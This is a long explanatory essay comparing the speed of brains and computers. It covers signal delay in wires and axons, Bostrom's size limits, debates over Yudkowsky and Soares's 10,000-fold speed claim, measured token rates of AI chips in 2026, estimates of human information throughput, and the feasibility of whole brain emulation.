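The wires on a chip are so thin that their resistance slows signals down. The current has to charge the whole wire through that resistance, much as it charges the membrane of a bare axon. A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so its delay is four times as long. A copper wire a little over a tenth of a micrometre wide has a resistance of about 1,000 ohms per millimetre and a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. The delay is about 0.4 times the total resistance times the total capacitance, which gives 80 picoseconds for 1 millimetre and 8 nanoseconds for 10 millimetres. Light in a vacuum would cover 10 millimetres in 33 picoseconds.

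Engineers solve this by placing small amplifiers, called repeaters, at intervals along the wire. These regenerate the signal, as myelinated axons do, so delay grows only in proportion to length. The signal takes very roughly 70 picoseconds to travel a millimetre, which is about 5% of light speed. At 2 gigahertz, it covers about 7 millimetres per clock cycle, while a large AI chip is nearly 3 centimetres on a side.

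In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell notes that signals travel about the same distance per cycle in brains and computers. The fastest axons carry a spike about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, the shortest gap between spikes. A signal in a wire, moving at half the speed of light, travels about 15 centimetres in a nanosecond, which is one cycle at 1 gigahertz. He concludes that evolution and engineers have both optimised their designs so that the fastest signals can cross the whole device in about one cycle.

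The match also holds roughly for ordinary connections, since a signal covers about 5 millimetres per millisecond in a typical long axon and 14 millimetres per nanosecond in an on-chip wire with repeaters. This is weak evidence that computer designers were aiming for the match, since clock rates stopped rising mainly because of heat. But if a machine's steps and signals were both a million times faster than the brain's, signal delay alone would not force the machine to be smaller than a brain.

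### Bostrom's size calculation

In the passage of *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom asks how large a system can be if a signal must get from any part to any other and back within 10 milliseconds. A signal travelling at 120 metres a second covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so a spherical brain could be at most 0.6 metres across. Its volume would then be about 0.11 cubic metres, or 110 litres.

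For an electronic system, Bostrom's answer corresponds to a signal speed of about 70% of the speed of light, or 210 million metres a second. A signal at that speed covers 1,050 kilometres in 5 milliseconds. A sphere of that diameter is slightly larger than the dwarf planet Ceres and has a volume of about 6 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres. The electronic system could have about 5 × 10¹⁸ times the volume of the biological one.

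The biological limit of 110 litres is far too generous because it assumes that signals travel at 120 metres a second, the speed of the body's thickest nerve fibres. A human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres, and Bostrom puts a sperm whale's at five times that, so both are far below the limit. At 5 metres a second, a signal covers only 2.5 centimetres in 5 milliseconds, and a brain of that diameter would be smaller than a ping-pong ball. Most of the human brain's long connections don't meet Bostrom's requirement, yet it works as a single mind even though a typical round trip between the hemispheres takes about 50 milliseconds, or 25 each way.

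### The trade-off between size and speed

Bostrom's planet-sized machine has the same 10-millisecond round trip as the brain he compares it with, so its size gives it no advantage in speed. For a mind to run *s* times faster, its round trips must be *s* times shorter, and so must its diameter. If signals travel at speed *v*, the largest possible diameter is *v* × 5 milliseconds ÷ *s*.

| Speed-up | Round trip | Diameter, light in vacuum | Diameter, glass fibre | Diameter, on-chip wires with repeaters |
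|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 70 km |
| 1,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.5 km | 1 km | 70 m |
| 10,000 | 1 microsecond | 150 m | 100 m | 7 m |
| 1 million | 10 nanoseconds | 1.5 m | 1 m | 7 cm |
| 1 billion | 10 picoseconds | 1.5 mm | 1 mm | 0.07 mm |

Volume shrinks with the cube of the speed-up, so a million-fold speed-up reduces the available volume by a factor of 10¹⁸. That cancels almost all of the size advantage in Bostrom's example. If signals travel at light speed, the remaining sphere is 1.5 metres across and holds about 1.8 cubic metres, over a thousand times the volume of a human brain. That is plenty of room if the machine's parts are as compact as the brain's, but today's supercomputers fill large halls.

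Allowing 50 milliseconds for a round trip, which is closer to the human brain's time, makes every diameter in the table five times larger. A machine linked by glass fibre could then be 5 metres across at a million-fold speed-up, and 500 metres across at the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. A large data centre would fit within 500 metres, although real networks also lose time in switches and other equipment.

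A fast mind could be larger than this if its distant parts seldom needed to exchange signals. Most of the brain's wiring is local. But with a million-fold speed-up, a 10-millisecond round trip across Bostrom's planet-sized machine would feel like nearly three hours, so the machine might work more like many minds communicating slowly than like a single mind.

### Erdil's two-square-kilometre chip

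The same trade-off came up in a discussion below researcher Ege Erdil's 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. An engineer who works on AI chips proposed building a separate multiplier for every connection in a neural network. Each multiplier could then deliver a result on every clock cycle, and they estimated that the network would run 1 to 2 million times faster than a brain. Nvidia's H100 chip has the equivalent of about 560,000 such multipliers.

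Erdil replied that a network with 10¹⁵ connections, roughly as many as a brain has synapses, would need about two billion times as much silicon as an H100. A single chip that size would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock signal shared by the whole chip could run at only about 300 kilohertz. That is 300 times the 1 kilohertz that the engineer had assumed for the brain.

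The engineer answered that nobody would build the machine that way. Large computers consist of many chips with separate clocks, and each cluster of chips could compute one layer of the network and pass the results on through optical links. This addresses Erdil's point about the clock rate, but not the delay. Separate clocks raise throughput because each cluster can start new work while earlier results are still in transit. But if each step in a chain of thought depends on the previous result, it can't start until the signals carrying that result arrive.

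We can estimate that wait from the engineer's own example, in which a person reacts to an event in about 300 milliseconds while signals pass through up to 187 layers of neurons. A machine a million times faster would have 300 nanoseconds. Light travels 90 metres in that time, so even if the arithmetic took no time, successive layers would have to be less than half a metre apart. The engineer allowed for only 1 metre of cable in total.

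On 2 square kilometres of silicon, each of the 187 layers would fill a square about 100 metres on a side. If a signal travels 100 metres from each layer to the next at the speed of light, it takes about 62 microseconds to pass through all of them. The machine would then react nearly 5,000 times faster than a person, well above Erdil's figure of 300 but far below a million.

Much of that delay comes from laying the silicon out flat. Stacked in sheets a centimetre apart, the same silicon would fit in a cube 27 metres on a side. Each layer would then fill a block less than 5 metres wide, and the speed-up could approach 100,000. Erdil raised the possibility of stacking, reasoning that a chip with such a slow clock might give off little enough heat. At 100,000 times human speed, however, the multipliers would have to work far more often than he assumed, and heat from the middle of the stack would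 be much harder to remove.

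## Whether faster components mean faster thinking

The more times a chip must switch in sequence for each neural step, the less of its ten-million-fold speed advantage carries over to thinking. Critics and defenders of the speed argument disagree about how long that sequence is and whether a real machine can run through it without delays.

### The 10,000-fold claim

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that spike a hundred times a second. They then suppose that the work of one spike takes a thousand switches, one after another:

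10⁹ switches a second ÷ (10² spikes a second × 10³ switches a spike) = 10⁴

The comparison uses a hundred spikes a second as the rate of the fastest neurons, but the fastest known neurons fire about ten times as often, which would cut the result to 1,000. A hundred a second does match the 10-millisecond neural step, which matters more for the speed of thought than the maximum firing rate. The other rate, a billion switches a second, is a clock rate, so the thousand switches are best read as a thousand cycles, enough for more than a hundred multiplications in a row.

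In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are predicting how fast a machine could in principle do the abstract work of human-style thinking, not what a full simulation of a neuron would take. They first describe a deliberately naive machine, in which transistors record which neurons are firing and fixed circuits compute which will fire next. They concede that this machine probably couldn't do a brain's work, because spikes differ in how they rise and fall, and that it couldn't learn, because its rules are fixed. So they allow hundreds of transistors to represent each neuron's state, and let that state change a thousand times in sequence for every spike. They consider this very generous.

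The allowance covers only the information a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether the neuron spikes. That computation includes adding up thousands of inputs and whatever processing the dendrites do. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors it would take, but they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand switches in sequence. Their only support for this is the general rule that biological computation tends to be parallel.

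The earlier estimate from a simulated pyramidal cell comes to about 8,000 clock cycles for a 10-millisecond step, eight times their allowance, though the estimate was rough.

### Work per spike and steps per spike

The passage started an argument online in autumn 2025. Critics objected that a spike is equivalent to far more than a thousand transistor operations. A neuron has a thousand synapses or more, so even at one arithmetic operation per synapse, a spike takes at least a thousand arithmetic operations, each involving many transistors. One critic would not rule out billions of transistor operations per spike.

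Defenders answered that most of these operations can happen at the same time. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 gates, or 20,000 transistors, yet it finishes within a few clock cycles. A thousand such circuits running in parallel take no longer than one. The defenders argued that the speed of thought depends only on serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. One of them instead defended the 10,000-fold figure by comparing the power density of brains and chips (see "The energy cost of running a brain faster"). A critic who had called the claim utterly false withdrew the objection.

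A small network shows when each count matters. Suppose it has ten layers of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron receives input from all 1,000 neurons in the previous layer. At 10 milliseconds a layer, living neurons would take 100 milliseconds to pass a signal through the network. To imitate one neuron, a chip needs 1,000 multiplications, 999 additions and a comparison with the firing threshold, a total of 2,000 operations. Imitating all 10,000 neurons therefore takes 20 million operations. Suppose each operation takes 5 nanoseconds.

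A chip with one arithmetic unit does the 20 million operations one at a time. That takes 100 milliseconds, so the chip is no faster than the neurons, even though its clock rate is millions of times their firing rate.

If the chip has a separate unit for every operation, it does all of a layer's multiplications at once. It then adds the products in pairs, reducing 1,000 numbers to 500, then 250, and so on until one sum is left after ten rounds. With the multiplication and the comparison, that makes 12 steps a layer and 120 for the network. These steps take 0.6 microseconds, which makes the chip about 170,000 times faster than the neurons.

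If the critics are right and each connection needs a thousand multiplications instead of the one in the simple version, the effect on speed depends on whether those multiplications can run in parallel or must run in sequence.

| Work per connection | Chip with one unit | Chip with a unit for everything that can run at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 multiplication | 100 milliseconds, as fast as neurons | 0.6 microseconds, 170,000 times faster |
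| 1,000 multiplications, side by side | 100 seconds, 1,000 times slower | 1.1 microseconds, 90,000 times faster |
| 1,000 multiplications, in sequence | 50 seconds, 500 times slower | 51 microseconds, 2,000 times faster |

Extra work of either kind slows the small chip badly. On the large chip, a thousand times as much parallel work adds only ten rounds of addition per layer, which reduces the speed-up by less than half. The critics are therefore right to count operations unless the machine has enough units to do the parallel work simultaneously, in which case the defenders are right to count steps.

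The same distinction matters when estimating how fast a chip can compute one round of spikes among 7,000 neurons that are all connected to each other. As one reader pointed out, the round is a single list of 7,000 numbers, so the chip multiplies a 7,000 by 7,000 matrix (a grid of numbers) by that list, which takes about 100 million operations. An earlier critic had assumed that the chip multiplies two such matrices, which takes 7,000 times as many operations, about 700 billion. That would take an H100 roughly a millisecond, so the critic concluded that the chip was only ten times faster than the brain, which takes 10 milliseconds.

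### The hardware that the serial-depth reply needs

To reach the fastest times in the table, the chip needs one multiplier per connection, which means ten million for the simple network and ten billion for the second row. The chip could reuse one layer's million multipliers for the next layer, but it would then have to fetch a million new connection strengths, or weights, every 60 nanoseconds.

In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the chip engineer who debated Erdil calculated that giving every connection its own multiplier in a real model with 175 billion weights would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. The engineer did not expect anyone to build such a system, because slower systems that share their hardware earn much more from the same silicon and power.

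Serial depth sets the highest speed that any amount of hardware can reach, and throughput determines how close a given machine gets to it. Thinking 10,000 times faster than a brain takes 10,000 times as many operations a second, however short the sequence of steps. Keeping every unit busy would reduce the silicon needed, but not the number of operations. Erdil puts the brain at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as one H100, though this figure is disputed (see "The argument from brain emulation"). On that estimate, a mind 10,000 times faster than a human one would need at least 10,000 H100s, all working on the same thought and rarely waiting for data.

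### Erdil's objection from real chips

Erdil argued in 2024 that the processors that run AI models spend most of their time on something other than switching. His example was Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) released in 2020. At its maximum clock rate of 1.41 gigahertz, one cycle takes 0.7 nanoseconds. From that figure, he worked out how long a language model needs to produce one token, the word or piece of a word it generates at each step.

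1. Reading a number from the chip's nearest store, the L1 cache, takes about 30 cycles. The larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350.
2. These waits add up, and starting each operation takes time too. As a result, the A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small. That is over 6,000 cycles.
3. A multiplication that uses most of the chip's arithmetic units takes at least 100 microseconds or so.
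4. A typical large model had about 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications in sequence, which makes 200.
5. At 100 microseconds each, one token takes 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce 50 tokens a second.

A model can serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but it must finish each token of an answer before it can generate the next, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Erdil concluded that clock rates are little guide to the speed of thought. He preferred to compare throughput, and he thought the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

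His calculation reflects a choice as well as a limit, because step 3 uses the time for an efficient multiplication, not the minimum time. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. The chip would then leave most of its arithmetic units idle, so each token would cost far more. Much of the gap between the clock rate and 50 tokens a second came from the higher cost of generating tokens faster and the design of general-purpose chips.

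### Speeds in 2026

Large models are still not much faster than Erdil's figure. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports 78.1 tokens a second, or 12.8 milliseconds a token, for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's largest model. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It comes with an optional module for speculative decoding, in which a small network predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. When the predictions are correct, one pass yields several tokens, so the model needs fewer sequential passes without faster hardware.

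Small models on special chips run far faster. The best comparison uses Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The model uses every weight once to produce a token, and a GPU keeps the weights in separate memory chips. At 16 bits each, the weights occupy 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so it needs 2 milliseconds to read them all and can produce at most 500 tokens a second for a single user. Storing the weights at 8 bits each doubles that limit to 1,000. Intelligibberish's *Taalas HC1* (2026) gives 594 tokens a second for the B200, which is between the 16-bit and 8-bit limits.

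Other designs avoid fetching data from separate memory. Cerebras makes a processor from a whole silicon wafer, 57 times the size of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it. Willison's *Cerebras Inference* (2024) reports that it ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1,800 tokens a second at launch, and a version with 70 billion weights at 450. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, goes further and builds a model's weights into the transistors of its HC1 chip, which can then run only that model. The company claims 17,000 tokens a second for each user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

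The table compares these speeds, which come from Intelligibberish, with the brain's by counting each of the model's 32 layers as one neural step. The brain would need 320 milliseconds for 32 steps.

| Chip | Tokens a second | Time per token | Speed relative to 32 neural steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 594 | 1.7 milliseconds | 190 |
| Groq | 600 | 1.7 milliseconds | 190 |
| Cerebras | 2,000 | 0.5 milliseconds | 640 |
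| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 0.06 milliseconds | 5,400 |

By this count, the HC1 comes within a factor of two of the 10,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. It generates a whole token in less time than Erdil allowed for one efficient matrix multiplication, so silicon itself isn't limited to 50 tokens a second.

The match is loose, because nobody knows whether a layer does as much as a neural step. A layer contains several matrix multiplications in a row, but the brain has at least ten thousand times as many synapses as the whole model has weights. The model is also weak by 2026 standards, and Taalas compressed it heavily, to what the company describes as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

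The HC1 has about 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven for each weight. That is too few to give every weight its own multiplier, so even this chip must share some arithmetic circuits among weights.

Erdil expected speed to fall as quality rises, because better models tend to have more layers and more weights. Special chips may avoid this slowdown, but Taalas has so far only simulated the result that would show it. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that the company has achieved 12,000 tokens a second for each user from DeepSeek R1, a model of 671 billion weights, on 30 chips. *Taalas HC1*, a post in the newsletter The Kaitchup, lists the same speed as a simulation. If real chips reach it, a model more than 80 times larger would lose less than a third of the speed.

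### Tokens, words and thoughts

A token of English text averages about three-quarters of a word, so token rates can be roughly converted to word rates. In The New York Times, Zimmer (2024) cites a Finnish study in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute.

| Activity | Words a minute |
|---|---|
| Typing, average | 51 |
| Typing, expert | 120 |
| Speaking, recommended rate for a narrator | 160 |
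| Silent reading, typical adult | 200 to 300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 | 765,000 |

DeepSeek's model writes about 22 times faster than a narrator speaks and about 14 times faster than most people read. On the HC1, the small model could produce 100,000 words, the length of a novel, in eight seconds. At three-quarters of a word per token, 50 tokens a second is about nine times human reading speed, though Erdil described it as not too far from that speed.

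None of these ratios measures how much faster a model thinks. A model does roughly the same computation for a token that finishes a common phrase as for one that determines the answer, and a larger model does more computation per token than a smaller one. Models also need different numbers of tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding tasks while using fewer tokens than any other agent it tested. A model that needs half as many tokens as another finishes in half the time if both produce tokens at the same rate.

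The usual measure of output speed also leaves out the wait before output begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* uses this measure, counting only the tokens that arrive after the first piece of output, so a model that pauses for a minute before answering can still have a high speed.

Words may not be the right unit for human thinking either. A chess player who sees a good move, or a driver who brakes, has made a decision without putting it into words. A comparison that covers such cases needs a unit that doesn't depend on language.

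### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister measure a task by how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that affect the result. A typist, for example, conveys nothing more by hitting a key slightly harder. Meister described the rate in bits per second to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

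An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

To check whether slow fingers explain the result, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying it means taking in 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, and then solved it in a little over 7 seconds. If the hands were the bottleneck, the solving should have taken much longer than the studying.

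Memory contests give similar rates. A champion who memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes took in 4.9 bits a second, and another who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18. Some other estimates are higher: 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, 39 for speech across 17 languages and up to 50 for recognising objects. The figure of 10 bits a second is right to within a factor of about five.

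The senses take in far more information than the roughly 10 bits a second that a whole person can transmit. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cone cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. Even a single cortical neuron can transmit around 10 bits a second, because it fires a few times a second at about 2 bits a spike.

"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" traces much of the gap between how fast the senses take in information and how fast people think to the fact that thinking is sequential. The retina and the visual cortex process a whole scene at once, but a person who faces two tasks has to finish choosing a response to one before starting on the other. Chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time. Markus Meister, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that the gap would be much smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each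 at 10 bits a second, and nobody knows why they can't.

The main objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what a nervous system does. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer that counting the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would raise the rate enormously. But he found the argument nearly airtight for conscious tasks.

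Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high data rates, estimates how much information Zheng and Meister's method leaves out. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he takes 14 groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second, so that describing the body's posture requires about 465 bits a second. This overstates the information in movement, because it treats the joints as independent of each other and of where they were a tenth of a second before. Angle's other objection is harder to answer. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into one hoop on seeing a cat and into the other on seeing a dog. Zheng and Meister's method would count one bit per throw and almost none of the skill in recognising the animal and making the shot.

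Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, interprets the 10-bit figure as the rate of high-level choices. A person solving a Rubik's cube chooses a turn a few times a second, while the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the details of each turn. On this reading, the estimate doesn't rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never shows in behaviour. Jiang leaves open how large such a stream might be.

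Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at thousands of bits a second. Their method for measuring typing gives 5 bits a word. By that measure, DeepSeek's model already writes at about 290 bits a second and Llama on the HC1 at about 64,000, or 6,400 times the human rate. But the method assumes that the output is correct, as when a typist copies a manuscript or someone solves a Rubik's cube. Fluent text that fails to solve a problem can have just as many bits as text that solves it, so comparing bits has the same weakness as comparing tokens unless the human and the machine are doing the same task equally well.

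### Comparing whole tasks

One commenter on Erdil's post proposed comparing how long people and machines take to do tasks that both can do, focusing mainly on the hardest ones. By that measure, the commenter estimated that the language models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Another calculated that a model producing 50 tokens a second writes 18,000 lines of code an hour, over a hundred times a programmer's output, but conceded that models at the time could write little beyond routine code.

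Whether a machine is faster than a person depends on how hard the task is. Erdil pointed out that in 1997 a chess program on a home computer needed vastly more time than the best players to play as well as they did, though it could produce a weaker move almost instantly. He agreed that AIs can be faster than people at particular tasks, but he rejected inferring a general speed of thought from those tasks, since by that logic a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

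Current models still take a long time to finish long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which a model has to operate ordinary computer programs. In OpenAI's simulations of the time taken, Astra needed about 40 minutes a task and succeeded on 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and succeeded on 65.7%. A model that wastes fewer steps can therefore be both better and faster, even though making a model larger usually slows it down. Both times are still far more than a thousandth of the hours a person might spend on such work.

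### Many copies and one fast thinker

A project can also finish sooner because more workers share it. In 2026 Jarred Sumner ported Bun, the program he created for running JavaScript code, in 11 days with about 50 AI workflows running in parallel. The port came to 535,496 lines.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, but each workflow averaged only about 970 a day, or 41 an hour if it ran around the clock. A model writing 50 tokens a second would produce those 41 lines in about eight seconds. The rest of each hour presumably went on reading the old code, reasoning, running tests and fixing mistakes. One workflow at the same pace would have taken 550 days, so the speed of the port came mostly from the number of copies. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, but they still show how much a project's speed can differ from that of any one thinker in it.

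A port suits this approach because the existing program already settles what each part must do, so many parts can proceed at once. Copies help less when the work has to happen in order. If a fraction *s* of a project must run in sequence and *n* equal workers share the rest, the project finishes faster than it would with one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

Engineers use Amdahl's law to predict the gain from adding processors, and it also applies to adding workers to a project. If 5% of a project must be done in sequence, 50 workers finish it about 14 times faster than one, and no number of workers can make it more than 20 times faster. One thinker running 50 times faster would finish the whole project 50 times faster, including the sequential 5%, if it never had to wait for anything outside itself.

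## The argument from brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Engineers would not need a theory of intelligence to build one. They would copy the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts affect each other, and the emulation would then go through the same steps as the brain does when it thinks. A faster computer would go through those steps in less time.

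### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the case in three premises.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. He concludes that AI will exist within centuries unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it.

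Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ seems to be one. Someone who rejects the first premise has to hold that something non-physical changes what the brain does and that no artificial system could do the same. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he finds little evidence for this stronger claim.

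He derives the second premise from the premises that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes and that simulating those processes is enough to emulate any machine. This supports emulation in principle, but it doesn't show that such a simulation could run at a useful speed.

The third premise is true almost by definition, since an emulation is a system that behaves roughly as the brain does. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argue that a system could behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. It can also be set aside under Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which doesn't require consciousness.

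The argument extends only to human-level intelligence. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, and he notes that past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a closer copy. But he thinks emulated people on fast hardware, or in large groups, might find some other way to build a more intelligent system sooner than we would. The argument therefore supports the claim that a faster medium could do the brain's processing, but leaves open whether the result would be a superintelligence.

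### Scan, translate, run

The standard account of the method is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. First, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. Next, software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies cell types and estimates the strength of each synapse. Finally, a computer runs the resulting model by repeatedly updating each part's state from the states of the parts connected to it. The model also needs a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom expect these to take a few hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what simulating the brain would need.

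*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour as well as the outward behaviour. It contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

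Emulating a brain doesn't require understanding how it produces intelligence, but it does require knowing how its parts behave. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a participant in the workshop complains that its 2007 white paper deals almost entirely with collecting data on structure. He doesn't consider it a roadmap, because it doesn't explain how to work out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly notes that a perfect scan is useless without a working model to run it. Emulation thus requires a theory of neurons instead of a theory of intelligence. A theory of neurons is easier to test in a laboratory but still far from complete.

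### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels at which a model might copy a brain, from large functional modules down to quantum states. They estimate the computing power needed at each level by multiplying the number of items to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. At the level of electrical activity inside neurons, for example, they assume 10¹⁵ compartments (short sections of a neuron), 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10²² FLOP/s.

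The table gives their estimates for a human brain running in real time. The last column divides these by the 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the supercomputer El Capitan, counting only the time spent on arithmetic.

| What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | FLOP/s | Speed on El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 1,700 times faster than the brain |
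| Spikes of every neuron | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1.7 times faster |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 5,700 times slower |
| Also the chemicals of metabolism | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 5.7 million times slower |
| Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 6 × 10²⁴ times slower |

El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, enough for only the first of these models. Simulating one second of brain activity with the model in the last row of the table would take the machine more than ten million times the age of the universe.

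Most workshop participants expected that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere from spikes to metabolism (the middle three rows). Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to track the states or positions of protein complexes. This was an informal poll of people interested in the project, so it is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how the brain works.

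Emulating a brain at any level coarser than atoms relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a model at that level can safely ignore finer detail. A program that imitates an old computer copies the bits in its memory and ignores the currents in its wires, because small differences in current don't change the bits. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, since small eddies keep affecting large ones. It isn't obvious whether the brain is more like the computer or the fluid. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's response, so small disturbances occasionally grow into differences in behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale separation at any level.

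### Penrose's objection

The mathematician Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computation can reproduce human understanding. He starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent set of mechanical rules for proving statements of arithmetic, provided the rules are powerful enough to cover addition and multiplication. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove.

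Penrose argues that no set of rules can capture everything by which mathematicians recognise truth in arithmetic. If one did, mathematicians could use Gödel's construction to find a statement that the rules can't prove, and see that it is true. The rules would therefore not capture their full ability. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made a similar argument in 1961.

The usual reply is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. The rules in a mathematician's head would be enormously complicated, and mathematicians make mistakes, so nobody can see that those rules never contradict each other. A mathematician can see only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the rules can prove that conditional claim too. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that their settled methods are sound. But a person can have sound methods without being able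 to recognise the complete list of them.

Penrose also needs a physical process that computers can't simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics isn't enough, because a conventional computer can simulate it, though often very slowly. He therefore proposes an unknown law governing how quantum states collapse, and he and Hameroff suggest that it acts in microtubules. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum states in microtubules would break down within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, some ten billion times faster than a spike. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute his assumptions, but they have to show that the states last long enough to influence neurons, because the theory depends on it.

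If Penrose were right, no conventional computer could emulate a brain, however fast it ran, and none could fully match a mathematician. Chalmers replies that people might still build a machine that uses the same quantum process as the brain. Transistor clock rates would not indicate how fast such a machine could think.

Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus in the same way. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols, but an emulation doesn't assume that it does.

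### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer can have human-level intelligence. They call the brain a complex system, meaning that it exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on its history, and keeps changing its parts and how they interact. They argue that mathematics can accurately model only systems with fixed parts and stable regularities, and that computers can run only mathematical models. They think machine learning has the same limitation, because training relies on stable patterns in data, which a constantly changing system never produces.

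This is partly correct, because nobody will predict what a particular person will think a week from now. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its starting state grow until two runs look very different.

But an emulation doesn't have to make that prediction. A weather model can't forecast the weather on a particular afternoon two months ahead, but it can generate realistic weather for that afternoon. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the same standard to brains. Random noise constantly disturbs real neurons. If the noise had been slightly different this morning, a person would have had different thoughts but still been the same person. If a model's errors are smaller than that noise, it behaves in a way the original person might have.

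This reply addresses chaos but not the way a brain changes over time. Over months, a brain grows and prunes connections and alters which genes its cells use, so a model with fixed rules would gradually become inaccurate. The emulation would also need rules for how those rules change. Nothing suggests that these processes follow no laws, but modelling them might require detail at the level of proteins or below, which would take 10²⁶ FLOP/s or more. Landgrebe and Smith's objection can therefore be read as a prediction that scale separation will fail, which experiments could settle.

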